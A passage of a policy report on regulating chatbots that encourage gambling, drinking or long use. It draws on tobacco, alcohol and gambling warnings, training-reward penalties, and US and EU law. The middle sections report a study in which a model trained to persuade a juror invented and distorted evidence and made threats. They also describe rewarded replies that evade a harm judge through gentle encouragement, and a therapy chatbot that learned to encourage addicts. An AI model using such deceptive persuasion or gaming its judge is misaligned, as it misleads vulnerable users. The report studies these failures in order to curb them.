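Large picture warnings on cigarette packs seem to prompt more smokers to try to quit. In an American trial published in 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues put labels on the packs of 2,149 smokers for four weeks. Of the smokers whose packs carried large pictures of the harm smoking does, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of those with a text warning on the side of the pack. That is a good result for a label, although many attempts to quit fail. The picture warnings were bigger and harder to miss than the text, so the pictures may not explain the whole difference. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback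 for Online Gamblers* describes a small laboratory study of gambling in which people also followed the advice in graphic warnings more often than the advice in text.

A warning also has to get people's attention at the right time. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students in which 83% could recall a message that popped up during play on a gambling machine, compared with 15.6% for a fixed message.

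Who writes a warning probably matters mainly because of incentives. In the trial by Bokobza and colleagues, the company's message was plain and factual, and it worked about as well as the researchers' own. But a bookmaker required to spend a fifth of its advertising budget on warnings gains if they attract customers, and a spending rule alone doesn't prevent this. Campbell and colleagues recommend that people outside the industry write the guidelines and that companies test each message before using it. The same advice would suit AI companies that earn more when users stay longer.

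### Break reminders in chatbots

Reminders to take a break are the chatbot warnings most like gambling pop-ups. California's SB 243, for example, requires companion chatbot operators to show one at least every three hours to users they know are minors. No one seems to have published a trial of such reminders, so the best available evidence comes from gambling.

According to *How Does Response Inhibition Influence Decision Making When Gambling?*, gambling machines in Australia, Canada and New Zealand interrupt play to tell people how long they have been playing. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* used records of 1.6 million sessions by about 70,000 online gamblers. Among the most heavily involved gamblers, 0.67% stopped playing immediately after a simple pop-up. The rate was about twice as high, at 1.39%, after a fuller message that also compared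 players with others and addressed mistaken beliefs about gambling. More than 98% still played on, and the comparison wasn't randomised.

A reminder may be even less effective in a chatbot, because the chatbot can keep talking. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes users whose companions ended every reply with another question. One man said that a conversation had made him feel better, which might have been a natural place to stop. His companion asked him to tell it more and added, "I've got all the time for you." A company that rewards its model for long conversations encourages the long sessions that its break reminders are meant to interrupt.

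A warning that appears after three hours of use can also come too late. Someone can ask about a bet, get encouragement and place the bet within five minutes. For this kind of harm, a warning would have to respond to the subject of the conversation.

Many break reminders also tell users that the chatbot isn't human, and researchers disagree about whether this helps. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that it could make isolated people feel worse. They want research on the best wording before governments rely on such reminders. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that other researchers think reminders within the chat could help, partly because some users don't realise that chatbots aren't real. Neither view is based on a trial of the reminders,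 and both could be right about different users.

### Labels that say "AI" and labels that state a purpose

There is much better evidence on AI labels. In July 2026 Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that had instructions to win them over without revealing that aim. The chatbot was the same for everyone, but the notices differed:

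- One group saw no notice.
- Another saw a prominent notice, before and during the conversation, that the content was AI-generated.
- The last group saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and by 13.1 points with the AI label, so the label had little or no effect. Support rose by only 6.3 points when the chatbot's instructions were displayed.

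The AI label probably failed because it told people nothing new. They hadn't overlooked it, since 97.8% of those who saw it remembered it. But even in the group without a label, at least 98% knew they had been talking to an AI. People didn't know that the chatbot was trying to change their minds.

This result is encouraging for regulating sponsored chatbots. If a betting company tells its assistant to recommend certain bets, a regulator could require the company to show users that instruction. But half the persuasive effect remained with full disclosure, and people may start to ignore a notice they see every day. The trial was also about political opinions, and someone who already wants to bet may not mind that the chatbot agrees.

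Such a notice is harder to write for a model trained on an engagement reward. Nobody has instructed the model to encourage betting, so there is no instruction to show. The company could truthfully say, "We trained this chatbot on users' approval," but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test a notice like that, and users couldn't tell from it which replies to distrust.

A warning on individual replies would be more useful. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each exchange with a chatbot to a second AI model, by default from a different company. If the second model detects any of 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery or overconfidence, a small marker appears under the reply, and users can click it for an explanation. The extension doesn't need the chatbot company's cooperation, so the company can't weaken the warnings.

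Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of the harms AI can cause, but Elangovan and colleagues found no clear change in behaviour overall. With so few people and no randomised control group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Even so, greater awareness alone is weak evidence that a warning works.

### Training a model to win over a jury

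Changing the reward is meant to prevent the model from writing the harmful reply. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of doing this, after showing what happens without any safeguard.

The researchers used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and received a numbered list of the evidence in each case. Over three rounds, it tried to persuade a juror, played by a larger model, that the defendant was guilty. After each round, the juror gave a probability of guilt. The researchers trained the prosecutor on 1,121 cases and kept 100 for testing.

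Let μ₀ be the juror's probability of guilt at the start, μ₃ the probability after the last round, and *f* a score for answering in the right format. The reward was

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1*f*

If the juror moves from 10% to 80%, the prosecutor earns 0.7 points, plus up to 0.1 for format. Like the rewards for clicks and hearts described earlier, this reward does not depend on whether the argument is true.

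Training made both models much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror who started out 10% sure of guilt, the untrained model with 4 billion parameters raised that figure by an average of 49 percentage points, and the one with 8 billion raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by an average of 86 points, to 96%.

The prosecutor also became much less honest. Wei and colleagues had an AI judge check each argument for 42 strategies. They classed 11 of these as "misaligned", including inventing evidence, distorting real evidence, making threats and telling the juror what to believe. After 100 steps of training, the number of different misaligned strategies per game had risen by more than 25%, and the number of invented claims had more than quadrupled. Against stubborn jurors, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six. In the case of a sailor's stolen bag, for example,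 the prosecutor cited a made-up surveillance video from a pub.

Part of this increase comes from the juror's instructions, which said that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence presented was always true. The juror therefore had no reason to discount an invented witness. A user who can check a claim, or who has been misled before, would be harder to fool, but people often ask a chatbot about things they can't easily check.

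The experiment also rewarded the model for changing someone's mind rather than pleasing them, so it more closely resembles training a betting company's sales assistant on sign-ups than training a general chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. But both kinds of reward depend on the result, regardless of how the model gets it.

### Why honest arguments also earned rewards

Removing the lies did not remove all the persuasion, so lies were not the only thing that persuaded the juror. To find out what else did, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games and checked whether the juror ended up more convinced when the prosecutor used a particular strategy.

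A simple comparison would be misleading, because some cases have stronger evidence and some prompts make the model more persuasive in general. The team therefore adjusted the juror's final belief, *y*:

adjusted *y* = *y* − (effect of the prompt and model) − (effect of the case)

They made the same adjustment to the record of whether the prosecutor used the strategy, then calculated the correlation between the two. A positive correlation means that the juror tended to be more convinced than usual for that case when the prosecutor used the strategy.

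Distorting evidence, inventing it and dictating the juror's belief had some of the highest correlations. Logical argument and some of the other strategies that the team classed as acceptable also had positive correlations. Training rewarded both honest and dishonest persuasion, and strengthened whatever was easiest for the model. These correlations don't show how much each strategy would achieve alone.

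This is good news for a regulator, because it means a company can penalise dishonest methods and still have a persuasive model. But the list of acceptable methods would need changing for gambling, because it includes time pressure, creating a sense of scarcity and telling people things that confirm their existing beliefs. A bookmaker's assistant could tell a hesitant customer that an offer ends at kick-off without using any of the 11 misaligned strategies.

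### Comparing the safeguards

Wei and colleagues first gave the prosecutor model written guidance that defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. This slightly reduced its use of misaligned strategies before persuasion training, but the effect wore off as training continued. The model's written reasoning sometimes identified the prohibited strategies, but the model used them anyway.

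Next, before persuasion training began, they trained the prosecutor to imitate clean demonstrations, which were 614 games in which the AI judge found no misaligned strategy. In one version, the prosecutor's own original model had played these games. In another, GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI, had played them. The demonstrations helped more than guidance alone, but most of the benefit again faded once training rewarded only persuasion.

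The third method changed the reward itself. For each misaligned strategy *k*, let *x*ₖ be 1 if the judge found it in the game and 0 if not. The new reward was

*r* = μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1*f* − 0.3 × Σ *x*ₖ

A misaligned strategy now had to raise the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points to be worth using. The table shows the results for both models, with the 4-billion-parameter model first.

| Safeguard | When measured | Fall in misaligned strategies | Gain in belief shift |
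|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before persuasion training | 6.2% and 13.8% | n/a |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games | Before persuasion training | 19.2% and 27.2% | n/a |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games | Before persuasion training | 45.1% and 16.4% | n/a |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% and 55.3% | 27.3% and 26.0% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini's clean games and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% and 60.5% | 31.0% and 48.5% |

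The combination in the last row did best on both honesty and persuasion. Demonstrations from the model's own games added little once there was a penalty, so the quality of the examples seems to matter. GPT-5.4-mini's games probably contained honest arguments that the prosecutor wouldn't have found by itself.

The combination still reduced persuasiveness considerably. If its gains are relative to the original models' shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, the final shifts were about 0.64 and 0.55, roughly 25% and 36% below the 0.86 for the models rewarded only for persuasion. This reduction would mean lost revenue for a betting company, but it may be part of the benefit for the public. It would be a real drawback in a chatbot that helps people stop smoking.

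The last method was to teach the prosecutor to recognise invented evidence. Wei and colleagues had noticed that persuasion training made the models worse at this. When asked whether a claim it had invented was true, a trained model said yes more often than the original model did, especially in the middle of an argument. So some of the false claims were probably mistakes, not deliberate lies.

The team then trained the models on real evidence, paraphrased evidence, evidence with one detail altered and invented evidence. The models became almost perfect at spotting inventions, but used misaligned strategies about as often as before. The penalty reduced their use of those strategies without making them much better at spotting inventions. Even if a company shows that its chatbot can identify bad gambling advice in a test, the chatbot may still give it.

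The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion and invention. One reason may be that it counted each strategy only once per game. The prosecutor lost 0.3 for its first invented claim but nothing for later ones in the same game. A penalty for each invented claim might work better.

The measurements are also open to some doubt. The same AI model played the juror and judged the arguments. Human checkers agreed with 95% of its verdicts on misaligned strategies, but they checked only 30 games, and none came from the models trained on persuasion alone, which invented the most. The main findings held up in further tests with a 14-billion-parameter prosecutor, a different juror and two other settings, a house sale and nutrition advice. All the listeners were AI models, so the loss of persuasiveness could be different with real people.

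### How heavy the penalty has to be

The same approach can work for an engagement reward. In its simplest form, the score for a reply is

score = engagement − *w* × judged harm

where *w* is the weight of the penalty. Suppose a user who has just lost money asks whether to bet again. A reply that encourages the bet has an engagement score of 0.8 and a harm score of 1. A reply that suggests stopping for the night has an engagement score of 0.6 and a harm score of 0. (All these numbers are invented.) The harmful reply wins as long as 0.8 − *w* is more than 0.6, so it stops winning when *w* reaches 0.2.

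Suppose the judge misses 4 harmful replies in 10, as El and Zou's judge did in a small check against human labels. If the misses are random, a harmful reply gets the penalty 60% of the time, and its average score is 0.8 − 0.6*w*. The weight must then exceed 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

| Weight | Harmful reply, perfect judge | Harmful reply, judge misses 4 in 10 | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
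| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

A company can make up for a poor judge by raising the penalty's weight if the judge's misses are random, but they rarely are. Suppose the judge catches every blunt encouragement to bet but never catches a gentle one, such as "you know your own luck best". If the gentle reply has an engagement score of 0.75, it scores higher than the safe reply's 0.60 whatever the weight, because the judge never applies the penalty. It also scores higher than the blunt reply once the weight passes 0.05. Training would then replace blunt encouragement with gentle encouragement, and the judge would detect no harm even though the replies still encouraged betting. The filters that Williams and colleagues tried failed in a similar way.

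A single penalty weight may also fail to protect vulnerable users. If a user with a gambling addiction would score the harmful reply 1.0 and the safe one 0.4, the weight has to exceed 0.6 with a perfect judge, and 1.0 with the judge that misses 4 in 10 harmful replies. A company that tested its penalty on average users might choose 0.4 without realising that it is too low for this user.

Very large penalty weights cause a problem of their own, because judges also flag harmless replies. If a judge often mistakes frank advice about gambling for encouragement, a heavy penalty trains the model to avoid the subject, even with people who want help to stop.

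A rule requiring only that companies include a safety term in the reward wouldn't be enough. The reward in Meta's experiment with heart reactions included one, and safety still fell.

### Whether a regulator can inspect a reward

The main objection to regulating rewards is that outsiders can't see them. Anyone can compare a warning with the legal wording, but to check a reward, an inspector needs to obtain and understand the company's training records and the judge it used to score outputs.

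Even then, the effect of the weight depends on how engagement is measured. Suppose the law requires a weight of at least 0.4. A company could measure engagement from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, so that the replies in the example score 8 and 6. The weight would then have to exceed 2 to change which reply wins, and a weight of 0.4 would have almost no effect. The rule also wouldn't cover a company that selects versions for engagement instead of training on it.

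Supporters of regulating the training reward can reply that this approach acts before the content exists. The hypothetical chatbot in the earlier example on exposure would produce 100,000 harmful replies a month. For each one, a warning would have to reach the user at the right moment, and the user would have to act on it. A change in training can make all of those replies less likely at once, including for people who ignore warnings.

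A regulator can also easily read a warning, but can't tell from the wording what effect it will have. The script of William Hill's video gave tips for safer gambling, yet a trial found that the video tripled clicks on a free bet. The regulator therefore has to test results whether it requires warnings or changes to the training reward. It can test a chatbot's replies without seeing the reward, for example by sending messages from simulated users who have just lost money.

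When a company trains a model on engagement, changing the training reward is a better main tool than warning users because it deals with the cause of harmful replies. The evidence for changing the reward comes from small models and simulated listeners, but the evidence that chatbot warnings change behaviour is even weaker. The regulator should set a limit on harmful replies and let the company work out the reward weighting that meets it.

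Warnings are more useful where changing the reward can't help. A penalty in training may not stop a sponsored assistant that has instructions to sell. Showing users those instructions halved their effect in the one good trial. A warning tool in the user's browser can also cover a chatbot whose developer the regulator has no power over, although the people most at risk may be the least likely to install one.

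## Deciding who enforces the rule and what the law allows

A limit on harmful replies needs someone to measure them and to punish companies that exceed it. It also has to survive a lawsuit from those companies. With tobacco and alcohol, governments have left enforcement to industry bodies, given it to regulators, or relied on injured people and states to sue.

### Industry codes

In 2017 Jonathan Noel and colleagues published a systematic review of 96 publications on alcohol marketing and the industry's own codes. Forty-four studies examined what advertisements contained, and all found content that could harm children or teenagers. This is less damning than it sounds, because a study counted even if it found only a few such advertisements, and people disagree about what appeals to teenagers.

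The results on exposure are harder to dismiss. Companies were complying better with their limits on the share of young people in an audience, yet young people's exposure to alcohol advertising had risen. A percentage limit doesn't cap the amount of advertising, so a brewer can comply fully and still advertise more every year.

Industry bodies also have weaker penalties than governments. *Review of alcohol marketing restrictions in seven European countries* (Scobie, Patterson and colleagues, 2022) compared enforcement across those countries. Ireland's advertising standards body, which the advertising industry funds, could fine, suspend or expel its members. In Finland, Norway and Sweden, government bodies did all the enforcement, and a company could lose its licence.

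A code is still useful for giving advice before an advertisement appears. Norway's health directorate can offer guidance on a planned campaign, but free speech principles prevent it from approving or rejecting one in advance. An industry body does not face this restriction. But a company can rewrite its own rules whenever it likes, as OpenAI has done with parts of its advertising policy.

### Article 13 of the tobacco treaty

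The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, makes governments responsible for controlling tobacco advertising. Article 13 requires each party to ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of joining, including advertising sent from its territory to other countries. A party whose constitution doesn't allow a full ban must restrict promotion as far as it can.

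Very few parties ban every kind of promotion the treaty lists, although more than 60 countries meet the WHO's less demanding standard for a comprehensive ban. The United States signed the treaty in 2004 but never ratified it. The treaty has no court or inspectors of its own, so a government that misses the deadline faces little more than criticism.

The definition of advertising in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a more useful model for AI rules than the treaty's enforcement. The definition covers any commercial communication, recommendation or action with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, so regulators don't have to prove intent. However, the word "commercial" may exclude a chatbot's unpaid remark that one cigarette won't hurt.

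### What the tobacco lawsuits uncovered

American courts made tobacco companies hand over their files, which neither codes nor treaties had done. Minnesota sued the industry in 1994 and obtained tens of millions of pages before settling in 1998. The court ordered the companies to release tens of thousands of documents that they had tried to withhold as confidential legal advice. The Master Settlement Agreement later required companies to put documents online, and researchers still use them.

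The documents contained evidence of the companies' intent that surveys could not have provided. For example, a 1974 marketing presentation to R.J. Reynolds's directors described people aged 14 to 24 as "tomorrow's cigarette business". In 2006 a federal judge relied heavily on these kinds of documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades, including about marketing to young people.

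But the process was slow. The government filed that case in 1999, and the corrective advertisements the judge ordered didn't start running in newspapers and on television until 2017. Courts also don't reliably help individuals. As described earlier, British judges have rejected several claims by gamblers.

For AI, the equivalent files would be training records, reward weights and the results of A/B tests. A regulator with the power to demand these from the start wouldn't have to wait for someone who had been hurt to sue.

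### How four alcohol laws worked in practice

Purves, Gadsby and colleagues (2022), in *Alcohol Marketing Restrictions*, interviewed 23 people who had helped develop, run or study alcohol marketing laws in the same seven countries. Most were officials or public health campaigners, so their accounts of the industry's motives are one-sided. They are more convincing about what made a law hard to enforce, because they admit their own failures.

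Much of the difficulty in enforcing advertising laws came from their definitions. A 1997 Lithuanian law allowed advertising within limits, but officials struggled to convince courts that an advertisement appealed especially to children when the company said it was for adults. France's Loi Évin instead lists what an advertisement may contain. A lawyer who works with French campaigners estimated that about 85% of lawsuits over breaches of the law succeed.

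Norway's ban on alcohol advertising covers every medium and method, so it didn't need rewriting when social media arrived. But in 2016 the government added about 20 exceptions, including one for "neutral" information in places where consumers look for it. Officials now have to judge individual adjectives, because "citrussy" may be a fair description of a wine while "superb" promotes it.

Nobody could write a French-style list of everything a chatbot may say, but a list could work for a narrow situation. For example, once a user has mentioned a gambling problem, the rule could allow the chatbot to explain odds and help the user stop, and prohibit it from recommending a bet or a bookmaker.

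In Ireland the main problem was delay. Parliament passed the alcohol act in 2018, but many of its measures needed further regulations on details such as the size of the text in health warnings. A campaigner told Purves and colleagues that the broadcast watershed was being held up because alcohol advertising on television was worth about 14 million euros a year. The watershed took effect more than six years after the act passed, and an AI company could replace its main model several times in that period.

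Foreign media weakened even the strictest ban. In 2011 the European Commission ruled that Norway had to adopt the European rules on broadcasting, under which a channel follows the advertising law of the country it broadcasts from. Norway therefore exempts foreign channels that obey their own country's rules. A law on chatbots could avoid this problem by covering all users in the country, wherever the company is based, but a regulator would still need to be able to enforce it against a company with no local office.

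Monitoring was limited everywhere. Norway had three or four people to watch the whole alcohol industry, and they depended on complaints from the public. In France, campaigners need an official record of a social media post before it disappears, and they have trouble proving who paid for it. French journalists found that the drinks company Pernod Ricard had paid influencers under secret contracts. Without proof of such a contract, the influencers risked prosecution rather than the company.

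A chatbot would be even harder to monitor through complaints, because its conversations are private and a user may welcome being encouraged to bet. The regulator would need access to the company's records, or test accounts of its own.

Penalties often came too late. In Norway in 2022, companies faced a fine only if they ignored an order to correct a breach, and by then the campaign had usually finished. Lithuanian advertisers did not mind long court cases, because their advertisements kept running in the meantime. Lithuania's alcohol control department can now get a court order within three days to remove an advertisement.

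A simple calculation shows why the Norwegian system failed to deter anyone. Let *G* be what a company gains from a breach, *p* the chance that it has to pay a fine, and *F* the fine. Breaking the rule pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*

If a campaign earns 200,000 euros (an invented figure) and one breach in ten leads to a fine, the fine has to exceed 2 million euros to deter the breach. When a company can avoid any fine by stopping after the order arrives, the chance of a fine is close to zero and no fine is large enough. Norway was drafting a law to fine companies for the original breach. Estonia had already raised its penalties sharply, and interviewees there believed that this had ended deliberate violations.

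With a chatbot, *p* could be much higher, because the product stays available and a regulator can test it thousands of times. A moderate fine might then be enough, as long as it applied from the first breach.

### The American test for advertising bans

In the United States, any such rule would face the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Advertising has weaker protection than political or artistic speech. The Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about New York's ban on advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. A court asks four questions:

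1. Does the advertisement concern something legal, without being misleading? If not, the government can ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

The Court accepted that advertising affects demand for electricity, but New York lost on the last question because its ban also covered advertisements for efficient equipment that would have saved energy.

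*Lorillard v. Reilly* (2001) applied the test to tobacco. Massachusetts had banned outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds. Inside shops in those areas, advertisements had to be at least five feet above the floor. Federal law overrode the state's rules on cigarette advertising, so the Court applied the test only to the rules on cigars and smokeless tobacco.

The parties didn't dispute the first two questions at that stage. On the third, the Court found enough evidence that advertising influences young people to support the outdoor ban. But the ban failed on the fourth, because it would have closed 87% to 91% of the state's three largest cities to outdoor advertising, and Massachusetts had paid too little attention to adults' interest in learning about a legal product. The five-foot rule failed on both the third and the fourth. The Court pointed out that some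 children are taller than five feet and that shorter children can look up and see the advertising.

The Court upheld one Massachusetts rule, which required shops to keep tobacco behind the counter. The Court treated this as a rule about how shops sell a product, not about what they may say.

A ban with too many exemptions can also fail in court. In 1999 the Court struck down a federal ban on broadcast advertising for casinos, as applied in states where casinos were legal, partly because it had so many exemptions that it couldn't achieve much. An American legislature therefore has less room to choose than the earlier comparison of partial and full bans suggests, because a court may strike down a broad ban for covering too much or a partial one for doing too little.

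The Master Settlement Agreement avoided these problems because the companies consented to its restrictions. A law imposing the same terms would probably have failed in court.

### Speech, advertising or product design

How courts would treat a chatbot's reply depends on how they classify it. A sponsored recommendation is the easiest case. If a bookmaker pays for a chatbot to suggest a bet, the suggestion is commercial speech and *Central Hudson* applies. If the chatbot presents the suggestion as independent advice, it is probably misleading and therefore unprotected. An openly sponsored recommendation is harder to ban. A rule protecting only users who have shown signs of a gambling problem would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one covering every adult.

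An unpaid reply that encourages drinking doesn't fit the usual idea of commercial speech, because it doesn't propose a sale. Developers can argue that it has full protection, like a novel or a film. If courts agreed, a law that singled it out for its content would have to be the least restrictive way of meeting a compelling need, and few laws pass that test. In 2011 the Supreme Court used that test to strike down California's ban on selling violent video games to children.

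The third possibility is that the reply is part of a product, and the company would be responsible if its design is defective. Megan Garcia brought such a claim against Character Technologies, a maker of companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and let most of the case go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on the question.

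The product argument is strongest when it concerns a choice the company made before any conversation, such as training on thumbs-up ratings without checking for harm, and weaker when the complaint is about one sentence of output. Developers can also point out that users have their own right to receive information, whether or not a machine has rights as a speaker.

### California's law on addictive feeds

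The closest test so far is California's SB 976, a social media law that bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on their past behaviour without a parent's consent. It also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day, and from 2027 requires companies to assess users' ages. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, upheld most of the law against a trade group's challenge but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases.

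*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the trial judge, Edward Davila, refused to block the contested parts of the law on 5 August 2026. Davila accepted that content moderation can be expressive, because a company that removes posts about self-harm is making a value judgment. But he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". For example, a platform shows someone cat videos because it predicts that they will watch them, not because it wants to express a view about cats.

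Davila refused again that month to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. The companies' appeal is now before the Ninth Circuit and appears to be undecided. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in a brief that the law also violates the rights of teenagers, who lose access to other people's recommended posts (summarised in Mackey (2026), *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*). California filed its defence in October (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

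Davila's reasoning would help a regulator restrict engagement rewards, because a reward based on clicks also predicts what people will like without expressing an opinion about it. But a chatbot writes its own sentences, whereas a feed arranges other people's posts, so a judge may find it harder to treat a chatbot's advice as just a reflection of the user's preferences.

Under Davila's distinction, a company that trains its model partly on written principles has a better claim to free speech than one that trains only on clicks, because it is making value judgments. A law that relied on this distinction would be easiest to defend when applied to the most careless developers. Others could try to escape it by adding a few principles to their training, whether or not these made the model safer.

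### The social media addiction trials

Lawsuits over addictive design have moved faster than legislation. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a young woman who said she became addicted to social media as a child. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July.

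Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay because of Section 230, a federal law that shields companies from liability for content other people post. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 similar suits continue without deciding how far Section 230 protects the companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*). The court said it couldn't hear Meta's appeal yet, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but doesn't give immunity from being sued (Law360, *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*).

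Chatbot companies are probably more exposed to liability than social networks, because Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, and a chatbot's encouragement to bet is the company's own output. No appeals court seems to have settled this.

Later in August Meta settled with a group of states that had accused it of breaking consumer protection and children's privacy laws. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that a federal judge approved the $17.1 billion deal, which covers 29 states, on 26 August. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

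The money is spread over ten years, at up to $1.7 billion a year. That is less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the changes to its products may matter more. Fortune (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block between midnight and 6am, and hidden like counts. Meta must also offer young users a feed without personalisation, according to The Record.

Nearly all of this concerns the interface. A teenager can avoid the recommendation system by choosing an ordinary feed, but the main terms don't change what that system learns to maximise. If Meta's system favours posts about drinking because people watch them, it can keep doing so for anyone who stays on the personalised feed.

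The independent auditor may be the most useful part for AI regulation. The auditor will have broad access to information for five years and can take concerns directly to the states' attorneys general. PBS reports that the auditor will assess whether Meta has introduced the safety features and how well they work. Neither the alcohol codes nor most of the alcohol laws provide for anything similar.

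### European law

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a ban on harmful promotion by AI. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

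Both prohibitions apply to a system's objective or effect. The Commission's 2025 guidelines accept that a model can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it to, including through training on human feedback. Williams and colleagues' therapy chatbot, which learned to encourage addicts, could therefore be illegal in Europe even though nobody had instructed it to target them.

Proving a violation would still be hard. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot seriously impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, and that significant harm was likely. A chatbot that simply agrees with a user who already wants a drink may not do that. Addiction isn't on the Act's list of vulnerabilities, although some people with an addiction would qualify because of a disability or debt. The Act's introductory text says that ordinary, lawful advertising practices aren't manipulative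 in themselves.

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, including risks to health and to minors. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok over a scheme that gave users points for watching videos, and TikTok withdrew the scheme. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law. TikTok disputes the finding.

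This law can affect an engagement reward indirectly, because the Commission can require a platform to change its recommendation system. But the law applies mainly to services that carry or search for other people's content. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, enough for the strictest rules on search engines to apply. Those rules may not cover a companion app with no search feature.

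The planned Digital Fairness Act may fill part of this gap. The Commission wants it to cover addictive design, manipulative interfaces and influencer marketing, and has scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Act can't bind anyone yet, since the European Parliament and the member states would first have to agree on a text.

Even an adopted rule has to be proportionate under European law. Purves and colleagues describe how Swedish courts overturned a ban on alcohol advertising in magazines, partly because the state could reduce drinking in other ways, such as through taxes and its retail monopoly. Norway's Supreme Court upheld a similar ban in 2009. An AI company could likewise argue that a warning would be enough. A regulator who wants a stricter rule could respond that there is only weak evidence that warnings work.

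### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user could think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images, and must remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on an agency having time to act.

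An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. They also passed AB 1064, which would have kept certain companion chatbots from children, including ones that put engagement ahead of safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors using such products.

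New York has a similar law, in force since November 2025. It requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human, and applies to adults as well as minors. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots lets a chatbot advertise a product only if it labels the advertisement and discloses any sponsor. The company also can't use what the user has said to choose or tailor advertisements, so it shouldn't show someone an advertisement for wine because they mentioned stress.

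| Law or settlement | Status in December 2026 | Message | Interface | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Not blocked, apart from like counts; appeal pending | No | Yes | Indirectly, by limiting personalised feeds |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Approved | Partly | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Yes, if manipulative or exploitative and seriously harmful | Yes, on the same terms | Indirectly, through its effects |
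| Digital Services Act | In force | Partly | Yes | Indirectly, through risk reduction |
| Digital Fairness Act | Not yet law | Unknown | Expected | Unknown |
| California SB 243 | In force | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content | Yes | No |
| New York companion law | In force | Suicide and self-harm | Yes | No |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | In force | Paid promotion | Labels | No |

None of these measures directly limits what a company may reward in training. Legislators mostly regulate the interface, which is easier to describe and inspect.

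### Matching the rule to the enforcer

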